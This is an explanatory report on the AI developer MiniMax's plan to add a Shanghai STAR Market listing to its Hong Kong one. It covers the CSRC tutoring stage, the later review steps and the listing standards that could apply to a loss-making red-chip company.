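# MiniMax's planned share listing on Shanghai's STAR Market

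## MiniMax and the step it took on 29 May 2026

MiniMax Group Inc. is an artificial intelligence model developer based in Shanghai. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026. On 29 May 2026 the company took the first formal step towards selling shares in mainland China as well. It signed an agreement with CITIC Securities, a Chinese securities firm, to prepare for a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology companies.

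Before a company may apply for a mainland listing, a securities firm must coach it under the supervision of the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national securities regulator. This is usually called tutoring in English, though some newspapers write guidance or counselling. MiniMax was still in tutoring in mid-October. CITIC Securities' second progress report covered 10 July to 13 October, according to Eastmoney's *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026).

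### The company

Yan Junjie founded MiniMax and is its chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2015 and spent more than six years at SenseTime, another AI company listed in Hong Kong, where he became a vice president. Yun Yeyi, MiniMax's president and co-founder, also came from SenseTime. MiniMax had 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025.

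MiniMax trains foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other products run on. It has separate lines for text, video, speech and music. Its main text models include M2, released in October 2025, M2.5, released in February 2026, and M3, released on 1 June, the first trading day after the company announced its Shanghai plan. The newest, M4, came out in December 2026. It has 2.74 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). MiniMax designed it to run efficiently on Huawei's chips, as cnyes' *#MiniMax 新聞* noted.

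MiniMax's consumer apps include Hailuo AI, which generates video. Two others, Talkie and its Chinese sister app Xingye, let people hold long conversations with AI characters. Businesses and developers pay to use the models directly through MiniMax's Open Platform. The company's 2025 revenue was US$79.0 million, of which 67% came from the apps. Although MiniMax is preparing to raise money from mainland Chinese investors, 73% of that revenue came from outside the mainland.

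MiniMax counted more than 236 million users by the end of 2025, and Yun put the number at around 300 million in late May, according to Liu (2026) in *MiniMax Plunges as Chinese ‘AI Tiger’ Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai*. The 236 million figure includes everyone the company had ever served, so it is a poor guide to how many people open the apps in a given month.

Yan has also changed how he describes the business. In the annual report he signed in April, the company planned to grow from a foundation-model company into a "platform company for the AI era". On 6 December he told a partners' event in Shanghai that MiniMax had become an AI-native infrastructure company, according to Securities Times' *闫俊杰：MiniMax已成为追求智能前沿的AI原生基建公司* (2026).

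Accounts differ on when MiniMax was founded. Bloomberg's *MiniMax eyes China listing, takes on AI rivals like DeepSeek* gives 2021, Liu gives December 2021, and China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* gives 2022. MiniMax's pre-listing document explains most of the discrepancy. Yan and a colleague who has since left set up the parent company in the Cayman Islands on 30 June 2021. The main Shanghai operating company, Shanghai Jizhi, followed on 3 November 2021. Research, and spending on it, began in January 2022, and the company describes itself in the same document as "founded in 2022 by a group of engineers".

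Sources that date MiniMax's founding to 2021 count from its legal incorporation, while those that give 2022 count from when it began work. A founding date of December 2021 matches neither of the company's two incorporations. The nearest event on record is the first funding round, which investors signed on 2 December 2021 and which valued the company at US$200 million. For a Shanghai listing, the place of incorporation matters more than the date, because the Cayman parent would issue the new shares.

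### The Hong Kong listing of 9 January 2026

Private investors had put about US$1.56 billion into MiniMax over seven rounds before it went public. The last round, in August 2025, valued the company at US$4.24 billion.

MiniMax then offered 25,389,220 shares at HK$151 to HK$165 each, according to its formal notice of the offering. Demand was strong enough for it to charge the top price and use both of its options to enlarge the sale. It issued 29,197,600 shares, then another 4,379,640 under an over-allotment option, which let the underwriters call for extra shares at the same price. In total, it sold 33,577,240 shares for about HK$5.54 billion. After costs, it received HK$5,293.39 million, most of which it set aside for research and development.

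Other articles give smaller totals. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO* gives HK$4.82 billion, which is correct for the 29.2 million shares alone, before costs and before the over-allotment. DoNews' *四年亏近27亿美元，2000亿AI巨头回A却被“泼冷水”？* (2026) gives about HK$3.8 billion net. This looks like an estimate from before the pricing, because the original 25.4 million shares, sold at the middle of the price range, would have raised roughly HK$4.0 billion before costs.

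About half of the money, US$350 million, came from 14 cornerstone investors, institutions that commit to a fixed purchase before the offering opens. Taibo's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026) lists US$65 million from the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, US$35 million each from the investment firms Aspex, Boyu and Janchor, and US$30 million from the Chinese internet group Alibaba. The part of the offering for small investors in Hong Kong was 1,837 times oversubscribed, according to TechNode's *MiniMax lists in Hong Kong as largest IPO* (2026). The ratio was so high partly because MiniMax had at first reserved only 5% of the shares for them.

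On their first day of trading in Hong Kong, MiniMax's shares opened at HK$235.40 and closed at HK$345, up about 109%, according to RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026). Zhipu, a rival Chinese model developer, had listed there the day before.

The listing left Yan in control. By April 2026 he held about 25% of the shares and 71% of the votes, because MiniMax has weighted voting rights, which give one class of shares more votes than another. Most of Yan's shares carry ten votes each. Alibaba owned 12.65% of the company and the game developer miHoYo 5.11%, and an executive from each sat on the board.

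### A-shares, H-shares and where MiniMax fits

Press reports on the Shanghai plan use several market terms that fit MiniMax only loosely. An A-share is a yuan-denominated share traded on a mainland Chinese exchange. Strictly speaking, an H-share is a Hong Kong-listed share of a company incorporated in mainland China. A company with both has an A+H listing.

MiniMax is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so its Hong Kong shares are not strictly H-shares. It is a red-chip company, one incorporated outside mainland China whose main business is inside it. Journalists mostly ignore the difference. Taibo and DoNews both write that MiniMax would have an "A+H" listing, meaning only that it would be listed in both Shanghai and Hong Kong.

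In its filings, MiniMax calls the planned shares "RMB shares". Its *內幕消息公告 擬發行人民幣股份的初步建議* (2026), the Hong Kong announcement of the plan, defines them as ordinary shares that buyers in China would pay for in yuan and that would be listed on the STAR Market and traded there in yuan.

### From 29 to 31 May

The plan became public over a weekend, in stages.

- On Friday 29 May MiniMax signed the tutoring agreement with CITIC Securities and submitted the tutoring documents to the CSRC's Shanghai office, as Liu reported. Its shares closed in Hong Kong at HK$840, which valued the company at about HK$264 billion.
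- On Saturday 30 May the CSRC published the news of the agreement. Nobody had yet confirmed the venue. The STAR Market was only what most people expected, wrote Zhang, in *AI firm MiniMax prepares for mainland China listing*.
- On Sunday 31 May MiniMax made its announcement to the Hong Kong exchange and named the STAR Market.

The Sunday announcement was an "inside information" notice, which Hong Kong's rules require when a listed company has news likely to move its share price. The CSRC had already published its notice, and MiniMax gave shareholders its own account before trading resumed on Monday.

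MiniMax's announcement commits the company to very little. The board had resolved to explore a "preliminary proposal" to issue RMB shares, and MiniMax said this exploration might include signing agreements with advisers and consulting regulators. The company had already hired advisers on whether it meets the STAR Market's conditions and signed a tutoring agreement. The announcement does not name CITIC Securities; that name comes from the CSRC's side. It also does not give the number of shares, the price, the amount to be raised or a timetable.

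MiniMax said any specific plan would need further approval from the board, a shareholders' meeting, or both. It would also need suitable market conditions and clearance from the authorities, including the CSRC, the Hong Kong and Shanghai exchanges and China's central securities depository. The company warned that the proposal might change and that the share issue "may or may not" go ahead. It committed only to publishing further announcements when there is material progress.

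Some of this is standard legal caution and does not suggest that MiniMax is having doubts, since companies do not usually hire a securities firm and register with the regulator without serious intent. The caution is also accurate, because on 31 May there was no offering for a shareholder to assess.

### Tutoring is not an application

Several reports overstated the step. Liu wrote that MiniMax had announced that it "plans to issue shares" on the STAR Market, and DoNews wrote that the company had formally started its A-share IPO. Wang and Woo, reporting for Reuters, kept closer to the text, writing that MiniMax was "exploring" a listing.

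Tutoring comes before an application and does not guarantee one. During tutoring, the securities firm examines the company and prepares it to meet mainland rules. The local CSRC office must then check that the tutoring was done properly, a step known as tutoring acceptance. The company can apply to the Shanghai exchange only after that, with a public prospectus, which reviewers can question. A company can stop at any point before applying without having been rejected.

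Two other companies that had already applied to list were much further along that week than MiniMax, which had only registered that it was preparing to. The Shanghai exchange had just approved a 29.5 billion yuan share sale by the memory-chip maker ChangXin, and it was due to review the robot maker Unitree's application on 1 June. Zhang mentioned both in the article on MiniMax, which may have encouraged readers to compare the three.

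### The reasons given, and the fall in the share price

MiniMax gave almost no reason for the plan. It said in the announcement only that it had kept the capital markets, including the STAR Market, under review since its Hong Kong listing. Journalists and commentators have given fuller explanations, mostly about money.

One reason for the planned listing is that building models costs more than the business brings in. Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026) pointed to soaring computing costs and persistent losses across the industry, and China Daily to the need for long-term access to public markets. At a government press briefing on 28 May, the day before the signing, a reporter asked when MiniMax would make a profit. Yan, the chief executive, answered that the core issue for the sector was still "how to accelerate development", which suggests that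 MiniMax will need outside capital for some time.

The other common explanation is price. Caixin wrote of AI developers racing to secure higher valuations at home, and Taibo cited unnamed analysts who said A-shares usually trade at a premium of 30% to 40% over Hong Kong shares. If MiniMax could sell at such a premium, it could raise the same sum with fewer new shares, and existing shareholders would give up less of the company. The timing also looked good, because the STAR Market's main index had just hit a record and was up about 30% for the year. Still, the 30% to 40% range is a rule of thumb from an anonymous source, not a forecast for a loss-making AI company whose Hong Kong share price had already risen fivefold in under five months.

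Liu also cited valuation, financing flexibility and brand reach. These are plausible motives for almost any second listing, and none of them appears in the announcement.

MiniMax's shares fell 15.71% on Monday 1 June, the first session after the news, from HK$840 to HK$708, reducing the company's market value to HK$222 billion. At HK$708, the price was still more than four times what buyers had paid in January. The shares fell another 5.72% on Tuesday, bringing the two-day loss to about a fifth.

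MiniMax's shares opened higher on Monday and fell only afterwards, as DoNews noted. Investors had known about the Shanghai plan since Sunday evening, so a lower opening would have been more natural if they had hated it. The conclusion in most headlines was that investors disliked the plan, and there is a sensible argument for that view because new shares dilute existing ones and MiniMax had not said how many it might issue.

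The Shanghai news probably contributed to the June fall, but how much is unclear because other things were happening around the same time. MiniMax released M3 that same Monday, according to Lin's *MiniMax explores Star Market listing after Hong Kong debut*. The week before, the rival developer DeepSeek had said it would make a steep price cut on its flagship model permanent. Taibo was already warning of big swings in early July, when many early holders would become free to sell. The stock had also peaked at HK$1,330 on 18 March and lost more than a third of that before the tutoring agreement became public. It kept falling well after June, to a record low of HK$168.30 on 20 October, according to Caixin's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026). That was HK$3.30 above the January offer price.

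## The steps from tutoring to trading on the STAR Market

Before MiniMax shares can trade in Shanghai, the CSRC's Shanghai office must check the tutoring, MiniMax's board and shareholders must approve the share sale, and the Shanghai exchange must review the application. The CSRC must then agree to register the offering. In early December 2026 MiniMax was still at the tutoring stage.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed | Where the result appears | MiniMax |
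|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring agreement and filing | CSRC's Shanghai office | 5 working days to file, 5 more to process | CSRC online platform | Done, 29 May |
| Tutoring | CITIC Securities, under the Shanghai office | At least 3 months, no maximum | Quarterly reports on the CSRC platform | Under way |
| Tutoring acceptance | CSRC's Shanghai office | 20 working days, not counting corrections | Change of status on the CSRC platform | In preparation |
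| Company approval | Board and shareholders | No fixed limit | Hong Kong exchange's website | To come |
| Application, questions and listing committee | Shanghai exchange | 3 months shared with the CSRC, plus up to 3 for the company's answers | Shanghai exchange's website | To come |
| Registration | CSRC | 20 working days, within the shared 3 months | CSRC and exchange websites | To come |
| Pricing and first trade | MiniMax and its underwriters | Within a year of registration | Shanghai exchange's website | To come |

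The limits for tutoring come from rules the CSRC first issued in 2021, the *首次公开发行股票并上市辅导监管规定*. A revised version took effect on 15 March 2024 under the CSRC's *中国证券监督管理委员会公告〔2024〕2号* (2024). The revision may have changed some details, but CITIC Securities has reported on MiniMax in line with the original timetable.

### Filing with the Shanghai office

A securities firm has five working days after signing a tutoring agreement to file it with the local CSRC office. The office has five working days after receiving complete papers to finish the filing and publish it. Eastmoney reported that the Shanghai office accepted CITIC Securities' papers on 29 May, the day it received them.

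For a company incorporated offshore, such as MiniMax, the supervisor is the CSRC office for the area where the company has its main place of business or its securities affairs office in China.

The file includes the agreement, evidence that the securities firm has approved the project internally, and the names of the company's directors, senior managers, controller and shareholders with 5% or more. The CSRC publishes the filing report and later progress reports, but it does not have to publish the agreement, which includes the fees and the plan for each phase.

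Little can go wrong at this point because the office checks only that the papers are complete. If something is missing, outsiders see no entry on the platform. A completed filing is therefore not evidence that the company is fit to list.

### What happens during tutoring

Tutoring is meant to give a company the governance, accounting and internal controls of a listed business. At least two members of the securities firm's team must be sponsor representatives, the licensed bankers who take personal responsibility for a listing application. The team teaches the company's leaders the law on share offerings, disclosure and the promises a listed company makes to investors.

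The classes are also for shareholders with 5% or more. Based on the April shareholdings, that would include Alibaba, miHoYo and Yan. A corporate shareholder sends its legal representative or someone in an equivalent position.

The tutoring period starts when the local office completes the filing and ends when the securities firm hands in a full set of papers for acceptance. It should last at least three months. MiniMax passed that minimum at the end of August, so the timing now depends mainly on when CITIC Securities thinks the company is ready.

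Securities firms must update their progress reports within 15 days of the end of each quarter. A company that files fewer than 30 days before a quarter ends can wait until after the next quarter to submit its first report. MiniMax filed 32 days before the end of June, so its first report was due by 15 July. The second report starts from 10 July, so the first presumably covered 29 May to about 9 July.

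### The second report on MiniMax

During the second reporting period, CITIC Securities carried out full due diligence on the company's business, finances and legal position. It also held classes and kept in regular contact with the other advisers, the law firm Tongshang and the accountants EY.

CITIC Securities found that MiniMax had set up its governance structure and internal rules but could apply them better. According to Eastmoney, CITIC promised to keep reviewing how MiniMax is run, suggest corrections and press it to follow its own controls. CITIC named no breach, and securities firms often make similar comments in tutoring reports, so the finding alone is weak evidence of a problem.

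CITIC Securities was pressing MiniMax to set clear business goals and make a workable plan for spending the money it raises. In June, Shanghai Securities News' *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速* (2026) noted that MiniMax had still not named a sum. The October report suggests that the company was still working out its spending plan over the summer.

For the next phase, CITIC Securities planned to improve how MiniMax runs itself and prepare for acceptance. Eastmoney took the mention of acceptance to mean that tutoring had entered its second half. That is a fair reading, though CITIC Securities gave no date and all successful tutoring ends with this preparation. As of early December, the October report was the latest known notice about the tutoring.

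If MiniMax is still in tutoring at the end of the year, its third report will be due by 15 January 2027.

### How tutoring can lapse

If a company ends its tutoring agreement, the securities firm has five working days to withdraw the filing. Under the original rules, the CSRC also treats a filing as withdrawn if the securities firm misses the deadline for a progress report more than twice.

One late report would therefore not end MiniMax's tutoring. If CITIC Securities stopped reporting, it would miss deadlines in January, April and July 2027, and only the July one would count as a withdrawal. Outsiders could see an outdated entry for half a year without knowing whether the company had given up. They can also watch for announcements in Hong Kong, where MiniMax is listed and has promised to tell shareholders when there is material progress.

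If a company changes securities firms, the new firm has to file again, but the tutoring time already completed still counts if the new firm accepts the old firm's work in writing. A suspension of the securities firm's licence would be more serious, because the firm could not submit papers for acceptance until the suspension ended.

### Tutoring acceptance

Before asking for acceptance, CITIC Securities must put the listing through its internal review committee. CITIC then sends the Shanghai office a report on the tutoring, the committee's minutes, its working papers and the preliminary opinions of the lawyers and accountants. It also sends audited accounts for the last three years and the latest part-year, and a prospectus that the committee has approved. Most of a company's application is therefore written before acceptance, but it is not yet public.

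The office's staff read the papers, visit the company and interview people, who can include the controller, directors and core technical staff. The office may also set a test on securities law for the people who took the classes.

The CSRC's local office does not decide whether the company meets the conditions for listing. It can issue its letter of completion while it still sees problems in the tutoring, in which case it passes them to the exchange's reviewers for closer attention. According to *全链条从严监管，旨在提升投资者获得感* (Huabao Securities, 2024), the CSRC strengthened this link in March 2024 by telling reviewers to make full use of the local offices' tutoring reports. The CSRC also told securities firms to look into the reputation of a company's leading figures.

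The office has 20 working days to finish once the papers are complete. Time spent on corrections does not count, so the wait can be much longer. The office may demand corrections only once. It must end the process if the securities firm has not made them within six months, or if the company or its advisers refuse to cooperate.

Outsiders can see a new status on the CSRC's platform. Ke (2026) reported in *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”；美图推出8款AI新品* that Zhipu's status changed to "tutoring acceptance" on 17 June. The securities firm's report on the tutoring also becomes public and should contain more information than the status change.

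The letter of completion is valid for 12 months. If MiniMax did not apply within that time, it would have to go through tutoring and acceptance again. Switching to a different board, such as Shenzhen's ChiNext, would require some extra tutoring and a new acceptance, but the three-month minimum would not apply again.

### Approval by the board and shareholders

Before MiniMax can apply to list, its directors must turn May's preliminary proposal into a plan that states the number of shares, how the money will be used and how long the approval is valid. Under mainland rules, the board must put the plan to shareholders. MiniMax must also meet Hong Kong's requirements.

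The board can vote before acceptance. Zhipu's board approved its plan on 1 June, about two weeks before its status changed. The announcement from MiniMax's board may matter more to existing investors than the acceptance notice, because it would probably be the first document they could use to work out how much the new shares would dilute their holdings.

A shareholder vote is unlikely to fail while Yan holds 71% of the votes, although some resolutions can fall under different voting rules. A failure would be public at once, since Hong Kong companies announce the results of shareholder meetings. Delay is the more realistic risk, because the board can decide not to call a meeting if it dislikes the price it thinks Shanghai investors would pay.

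### The exchange's review

Once MiniMax applies, the exchange has five working days to decide whether to accept the application. If it accepts, it publishes the prospectus on its website. Outsiders could then read, for the first time, a full account of MiniMax's business written for mainland regulators.

The reviewers assess whether the company meets the conditions for issuing and listing shares, whether its disclosure is adequate, and whether it belongs on the STAR Market. The CSRC's *首次公开发行股票注册管理办法* (2023), the main rules on registering new listings, give priority to companies with their own core technology, strong growth, a stable business model, market recognition and a good public image. Many of these criteria require judgement, so a company that meets every numerical test may still face hard questions. MiniMax must also choose a listing test that suits a loss-making company.

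The exchange normally sends its first round of written questions within 20 working days of accepting the application for review, and more rounds can follow. The company and its advisers have three months in total to reply to all the rounds. The exchange publishes the questions and replies, with some commercially sensitive details left out. These letters are often more useful than the prospectus because the reviewers choose the subjects.

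Since 2025 the exchange has also let some technology companies submit a draft for private review before they apply. The public sees nothing during this stage, so a few quiet months after acceptance would not necessarily mean MiniMax was in trouble.

The listing committee, a panel of outside experts and officials, then discusses the case. The exchange announces the meeting in advance and the result afterwards. The committee can find that the company meets the requirements, find that it does not, or postpone its decision. The Shanghai exchange's *股票发行上市审核规则（征求意见稿）* (2024) is a draft of its review rules that also covers red-chip companies. Under this draft, the exchange sends a successful application to the CSRC and terminates the review of an unsuccessful one.

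### Inspections, suspensions and withdrawals

The CSRC can also inspect an applicant on site. In March 2024 it set a target of inspecting at least a third of companies planning to list, and allowed its inspectors to arrive without notice. Before that they had to give five working days' warning, as Huabao Securities noted. Applicants had sometimes withdrawn to avoid an inspection, but now the inspection continues even if they do.

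The CSRC completed 20 such inspections in 2025, nine of them at STAR Market applicants. It picked 16 of the companies at random and the other four because of specific concerns. None of the 16 had withdrawn by the end of the year, and seven had already passed the listing committee, according to GMT8 Press' *CSRC reports on the on-site inspection of first-time issuers in 2025*. With numbers this small, it is hard to say how much the new rules have changed behaviour. Still, an inspection at MiniMax would not by itself be a bad sign.

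A suspension can be routine. For example, the exchange pauses its review when an applicant's accounts go out of date and resumes it once the company files new ones. Accounts in a prospectus are normally valid for six months, with a possible extension of up to three months. If MiniMax applied with accounts to 30 June 2026, they would expire at the end of December, or at the end of March 2027 with the full extension. It would then need newer audited accounts, probably for the whole of 2026. A suspension is more worrying if it involves an adviser's licence or an unresolved investigation, or if it lasts more than three months.

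A withdrawal ends the review, and the exchange's website shows the application as "terminated". The website also uses that word for refusals, so a reader has to open the notice to find out who ended the process. A company that withdraws can apply again when it is ready, but one that the exchange or the CSRC has refused must wait six months.

### CSRC registration

After the exchange approves the offering, the CSRC must decide whether to register it, and has 20 working days to do so. It works mainly from the exchange's opinion and the application file, but it can ask further questions or send the case back to the exchange for more work. The application's status on the exchange's website changes to "submitted for registration", and the CSRC later publishes its decision.

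Refusals are rare at this stage because companies that expect one usually withdraw first. A long wait after the file has gone to the CSRC is a more common sign of difficulty. The limit of 20 working days does not include time spent answering questions or making changes, so a two-month wait does not breach it.

Registration is valid for a year. MiniMax could choose when to sell the shares within that period, or let the registration lapse if market conditions became unfavorable.

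### Pricing and the first trade

MiniMax and its underwriters would then ask institutional investors what they would pay, set a price and allocate the shares. Institutions and the general public buy in separate parts of the offering. The CSRC's *证券发行与承销管理办法* (its rules on offering and underwriting) reserves some of the institutional part for long-term investors such as mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and qualified foreign institutions. A company may not subsidise or compensate investors for taking part.

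An offering can still fail at this stage if too few investors bid or if the company and its underwriters call it off. They would have to announce the failure. If the sale succeeds, the exchange publishes the date of the first trade. New STAR Market shares have no daily price limit for their first five trading days, after which they can rise or fall by up to 20% a day.

If CITIC Securities asked for acceptance in mid-December 2026, trading could start roughly between late May and late August 2027. The Shanghai office could finish in mid-January, and the exchange could take the application around the start of February. The exchange and the CSRC together have three months, which would run to early May, and MiniMax could use up to three more months to answer questions. The sale would then take a few weeks.

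Regulators can move faster than these limits, and the exchange has reason to hurry with AI companies. In June it issued guidance that opened one of its entry tests to developers of large models. But time spent on suspensions and inspections doesn't count toward the limits. A listing in the first months of 2027 would need almost everything to go right.

### Reading the next notice

- **Who published it?** A notice on the CSRC's tutoring platform concerns CITIC Securities' work. One on the Shanghai exchange's website means that MiniMax has applied.
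- **What is the status?** The Chinese labels are short and easy to confuse. 辅导验收 is tutoring acceptance, 已受理 means the exchange has taken the application, 中止 is a suspension and 终止 is a termination.
- **If it is a third tutoring report, what has changed since October?** Look for a finished plan for the proceeds, a specific problem with internal controls, or a new law firm or accountant.
- **If it is a Hong Kong announcement, does it give a number of shares?** Without a number or a maximum sum, shareholders still cannot work out the dilution.
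- **How old are the accounts?** Figures to 30 June 2026 will be of little use for a new application after March 2027.
- **If the process has stopped, who stopped it and why?** Expired accounts are routine. A refusal means a six-month wait.

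## Choosing an entry test for a company that makes losses

When MiniMax applies to the Shanghai exchange, it must state in its prospectus which listing test it is relying on. Most press coverage has focused on the fifth listing standard, which requires neither profit nor a minimum revenue. The exchange opened that standard to developers of large AI models on 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after MiniMax began its pre-listing tutoring.

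MiniMax probably does not need the fifth standard. Companies incorporated offshore and already listed abroad have a separate test, and MiniMax's market value is well above the lower of that test's two thresholds. Its 2025 revenue is also high enough for two of the other ordinary standards.

### The five standards

The STAR Market's listing rules contain five standards, and an ordinary applicant has to meet only one.

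| Standard | Minimum expected market value | Minimum revenue last year | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | RMB 1 billion | None with two profitable years; otherwise RMB 100 million | Profit in both of the last two years, totalling RMB 50 million; or profit last year |
| Second | RMB 1.5 billion | RMB 200 million | Research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years |
| Third | RMB 2 billion | RMB 300 million | Operating cash flow of at least RMB 100 million over three years |
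| Fourth | RMB 3 billion | RMB 300 million | None |
| Fifth | RMB 4 billion | None | State approval, a large market, an interim result and a clear technical advantage; drug companies need permission for a phase II trial |

Expected market value is the offer price multiplied by the total number of shares after the offering. Profit is measured before and after one-off items, and the lower figure counts, so a company cannot qualify through a one-off gain such as the sale of a building. These thresholds date from the board's opening in 2019. The exchange revised the rules in April 2025, but Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Revises the Stock Listing Rules and Supporting Rules and Guidelines* (2025) describes changes to company law and governance.

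Only the first standard requires a profit. A loss-making company with at least RMB 300 million in revenue has always been able to apply under the fourth, as long as investors valued it at RMB 3 billion or more. The fifth is for companies with hardly any sales, so reviewers have to judge the technology and the market, which is much harder than checking audited revenue.

The exchange's *Offering Requirements* also set general conditions for applicants, including at least three years of continuous operation. MiniMax meets the three-year condition whichever of its founding dates is used.

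### From drug trials to AI models

For its first six years, the fifth standard was in practice a route for drug developers. A new drug can take a decade to reach the market, and its developer may have no sales until then. Permission to start a phase II trial, which tests whether a drug works in patients, gave the exchange a milestone that another regulator had already checked.

No new companies then listed under the fifth standard for two years, although it stayed in the rulebook. China Securities Journal counted 20 companies listed under it in July 2023. The number was still 20 in mid-2025, and all of them were drug developers, according to 21st Century Business Herald's *科创板第五套标准拟扩容AI大模型 “梁文锋们”要来了* (2026).

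In March 2025 the CSRC said it would carefully bring the fifth standard back into use. On 18 June, at the Lujiazui Forum, an annual finance conference in Shanghai, CSRC chairman Wu Qing announced the main reform, a "growth tier" for unprofitable companies. The CSRC also said it would accept fifth-standard applications from AI, commercial space and low-altitude aviation companies.

The growth tier is a label within the STAR Market, not a separate board. Its companies carry a "U" next to their stock symbols, according to China Daily's *STAR Market reforms good for tech gains* (2025). The exchange published the details on 13 July 2025 and moved 32 existing unprofitable companies into the tier. Global Times' *SSE releases guidelines on setting up of a sci-tech growth tier* (2025) reports that the exchange set no extra entry requirements.

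MiniMax would join the growth tier automatically if it listed after a loss-making year, whichever entry test it used. Under the exchange's draft rules, *上海证券交易所科创板上市公司自律监管指引第5号*, a new member could leave after two profitable years with combined profits of RMB 50 million, or one profitable year with RMB 100 million in revenue. The notes to the final version keep that approach by requiring new members to meet the first listing standard before they leave. MiniMax already has the required revenue, so it could leave after one profitable year.

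To extend the fifth standard beyond drugs, the exchange had to decide what would replace a phase II trial in each industry. It started with rocket makers. Guideline No. 9 (*上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第9号*) requires a company to have put a payload into orbit with a medium or large rocket that uses reusable technology. On 17 June 2026, Wu announced the standard's extension to large AI models at the Lujiazui Forum, and the exchange published Guideline No. 10 the same day.

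The exchange also proposed rule changes that would help companies in quantum technology, robotics, brain-computer interfaces and other fields. Shen (2026), in *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*, reported that the exchange had amended those rules, but the exchange had published a draft for comment. Guideline No. 10, however, took effect immediately.

The reform has been slow to produce listings. By 21 July 2026, 24 companies had listed under the fifth standard, four more than a year earlier, according to China Securities Journal (2026). The STAR Market then had 611 companies in all.

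### The four requirements of Guideline No. 10

The guideline, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*, covers companies whose main business is developing their own large models, providing large models as a service, or building applications on them. Both general-purpose and industry-specific models qualify. The exchange groups the main conditions under four headings.

The first is a clear technical advantage. An applicant can point to important research results or a leading role in a national AI project. It also has to explain why its technology is among the best in the industry, with evidence such as the size and performance of its models, their robustness and safety, its work on multimodal models and agents, and how it obtains and manages data. Its rankings in major Chinese and foreign evaluations over the past year also count.

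As evidence, MiniMax can cite a June report in Shanghai Securities News that M3 ranked among the world's best models on several measures in third-party tests. But it will go out of date because of the one-year window. If MiniMax applied in early 2027, reviewers would want to know how M4 compared with its rivals' latest models.

The second requirement is an interim result, meaning that the company has released at least one model product that is in large-scale use when the company applies. There must have been no serious technical setback since. The guideline sets no minimum number of users, but the company has to present evidence such as the number of users or devices at the end of the reporting period, recent model calls, download rankings and examples of use in real businesses.

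MiniMax should be able to meet this requirement because it sells several models and earns most of its revenue from consumer apps. Its cumulative user total would be weak evidence, and recent calls to its models would better show current use.

Third, the company must have state approval, meaning the permits, assessments and filings that Chinese law requires for offering its models to the public or selling them. This is partly a paperwork test, but it covers each relevant product, and a missing filing could delay an application even if nobody doubts the company's technology.

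The fourth requirement is a large market, with clear customers and strong potential for growth. The company also needs a competitive advantage, for example in how far its research has progressed. The exchange does not specify a market size in yuan, so the applicant and its sponsor have to use their own estimates to show that the market is large enough.

Other articles add conditions outside these four headings. The company must be prominent in its industry and have a definite plan for making money. Its commercial prospects must not be so poor that they threaten its survival. It must comply with rules on data, privacy, intellectual property and online content. Any overseas business must also follow the rules on exporting technology and moving data across borders, which matter for MiniMax because it earns most of its revenue outside the mainland.

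In its notes on drafting the guideline, the exchange calls backing from experienced professional investors an important factor in judging a company's standing. The guideline only requires the company to disclose whether it has such investors. MiniMax's investors include Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, so it should do well on this point under either wording.

### Separate tests for red chips and weighted voting

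The five standards are written for ordinary applicants. MiniMax differs from such applicants because it is a red-chip company already listed abroad, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, and because some of its shares carry ten votes each.

The CSRC's rules for innovative companies listing under a pilot programme, *试点创新企业境内发行股票或存托凭证并上市监管工作实施办法*, give red chips two options. The first is a market value of at least RMB 200 billion. The second is a market value of at least RMB 20 billion, together with self-developed, internationally leading technology, strong capacity for innovation and a relative advantage over competitors.

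When the programme began in 2018, the RMB 200 billion threshold was the only option for large red chips listed abroad, according to Han Kun Law Offices, a Chinese law firm. The CSRC added the lower threshold on 30 April 2020. Han Kun explained the change a few days later and expected many more red chips to list in mainland China, but only eight were on the STAR Market by July 2026.

Market value here is the average over the 120 trading days before the company applies, converted at the official exchange rate on the day before the application. A company that has traded for fewer than 120 days uses its whole trading history. Averaging reduces the effect of brief rises and falls in the share price on whether a company qualifies.

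A company with weighted voting rights must also meet a test in the listing rules that requires an expected market value of at least RMB 10 billion, or at least RMB 5 billion with revenue of at least RMB 500 million in the most recent year. The test for unlisted red chips uses the same amounts. MiniMax cannot use that test because it is listed in Hong Kong, but the listing does not affect the weighted-voting test.

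### What MiniMax's numbers allow

When MiniMax signed the tutoring agreement on 29 May 2026, its market value was HK$263.5 billion. By 16 October it had fallen to HK$65.2 billion. In June, Shen converted RMB 4 billion to US$591 million, which implies a rate of about RMB 0.87 per Hong Kong dollar. At that rate, MiniMax's value fell from about RMB 229 billion to about RMB 57 billion. Its 2025 revenue of US$79.0 million comes to about RMB 535 million.

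| Test | 29 May (RMB 229 billion) | 16 October (RMB 57 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First standard | Fails: no profit | Fails: no profit |
| Second standard | Meets the numbers | Meets the numbers |
| Third standard | Fails: negative operating cash flow | Fails: negative operating cash flow |
| Fourth standard | Meets the numbers | Meets the numbers |
| Fifth standard | High enough value; reviewers judge the rest | High enough value; reviewers judge the rest |
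| Red chip, RMB 200 billion | Above on the day; depends on the average | Almost certainly fails |
| Red chip, RMB 20 billion | High enough value; reviewers judge the technology | High enough value; reviewers judge the technology |
| Weighted voting | Meets both options | Meets both options |

These results use the Hong Kong value in place of the expected value in Shanghai, which will depend on the offer price. The thresholds are so far below MiniMax's value that the substitution makes little difference. MiniMax also meets the second standard's research condition, because it spends more on research than it earns in revenue.

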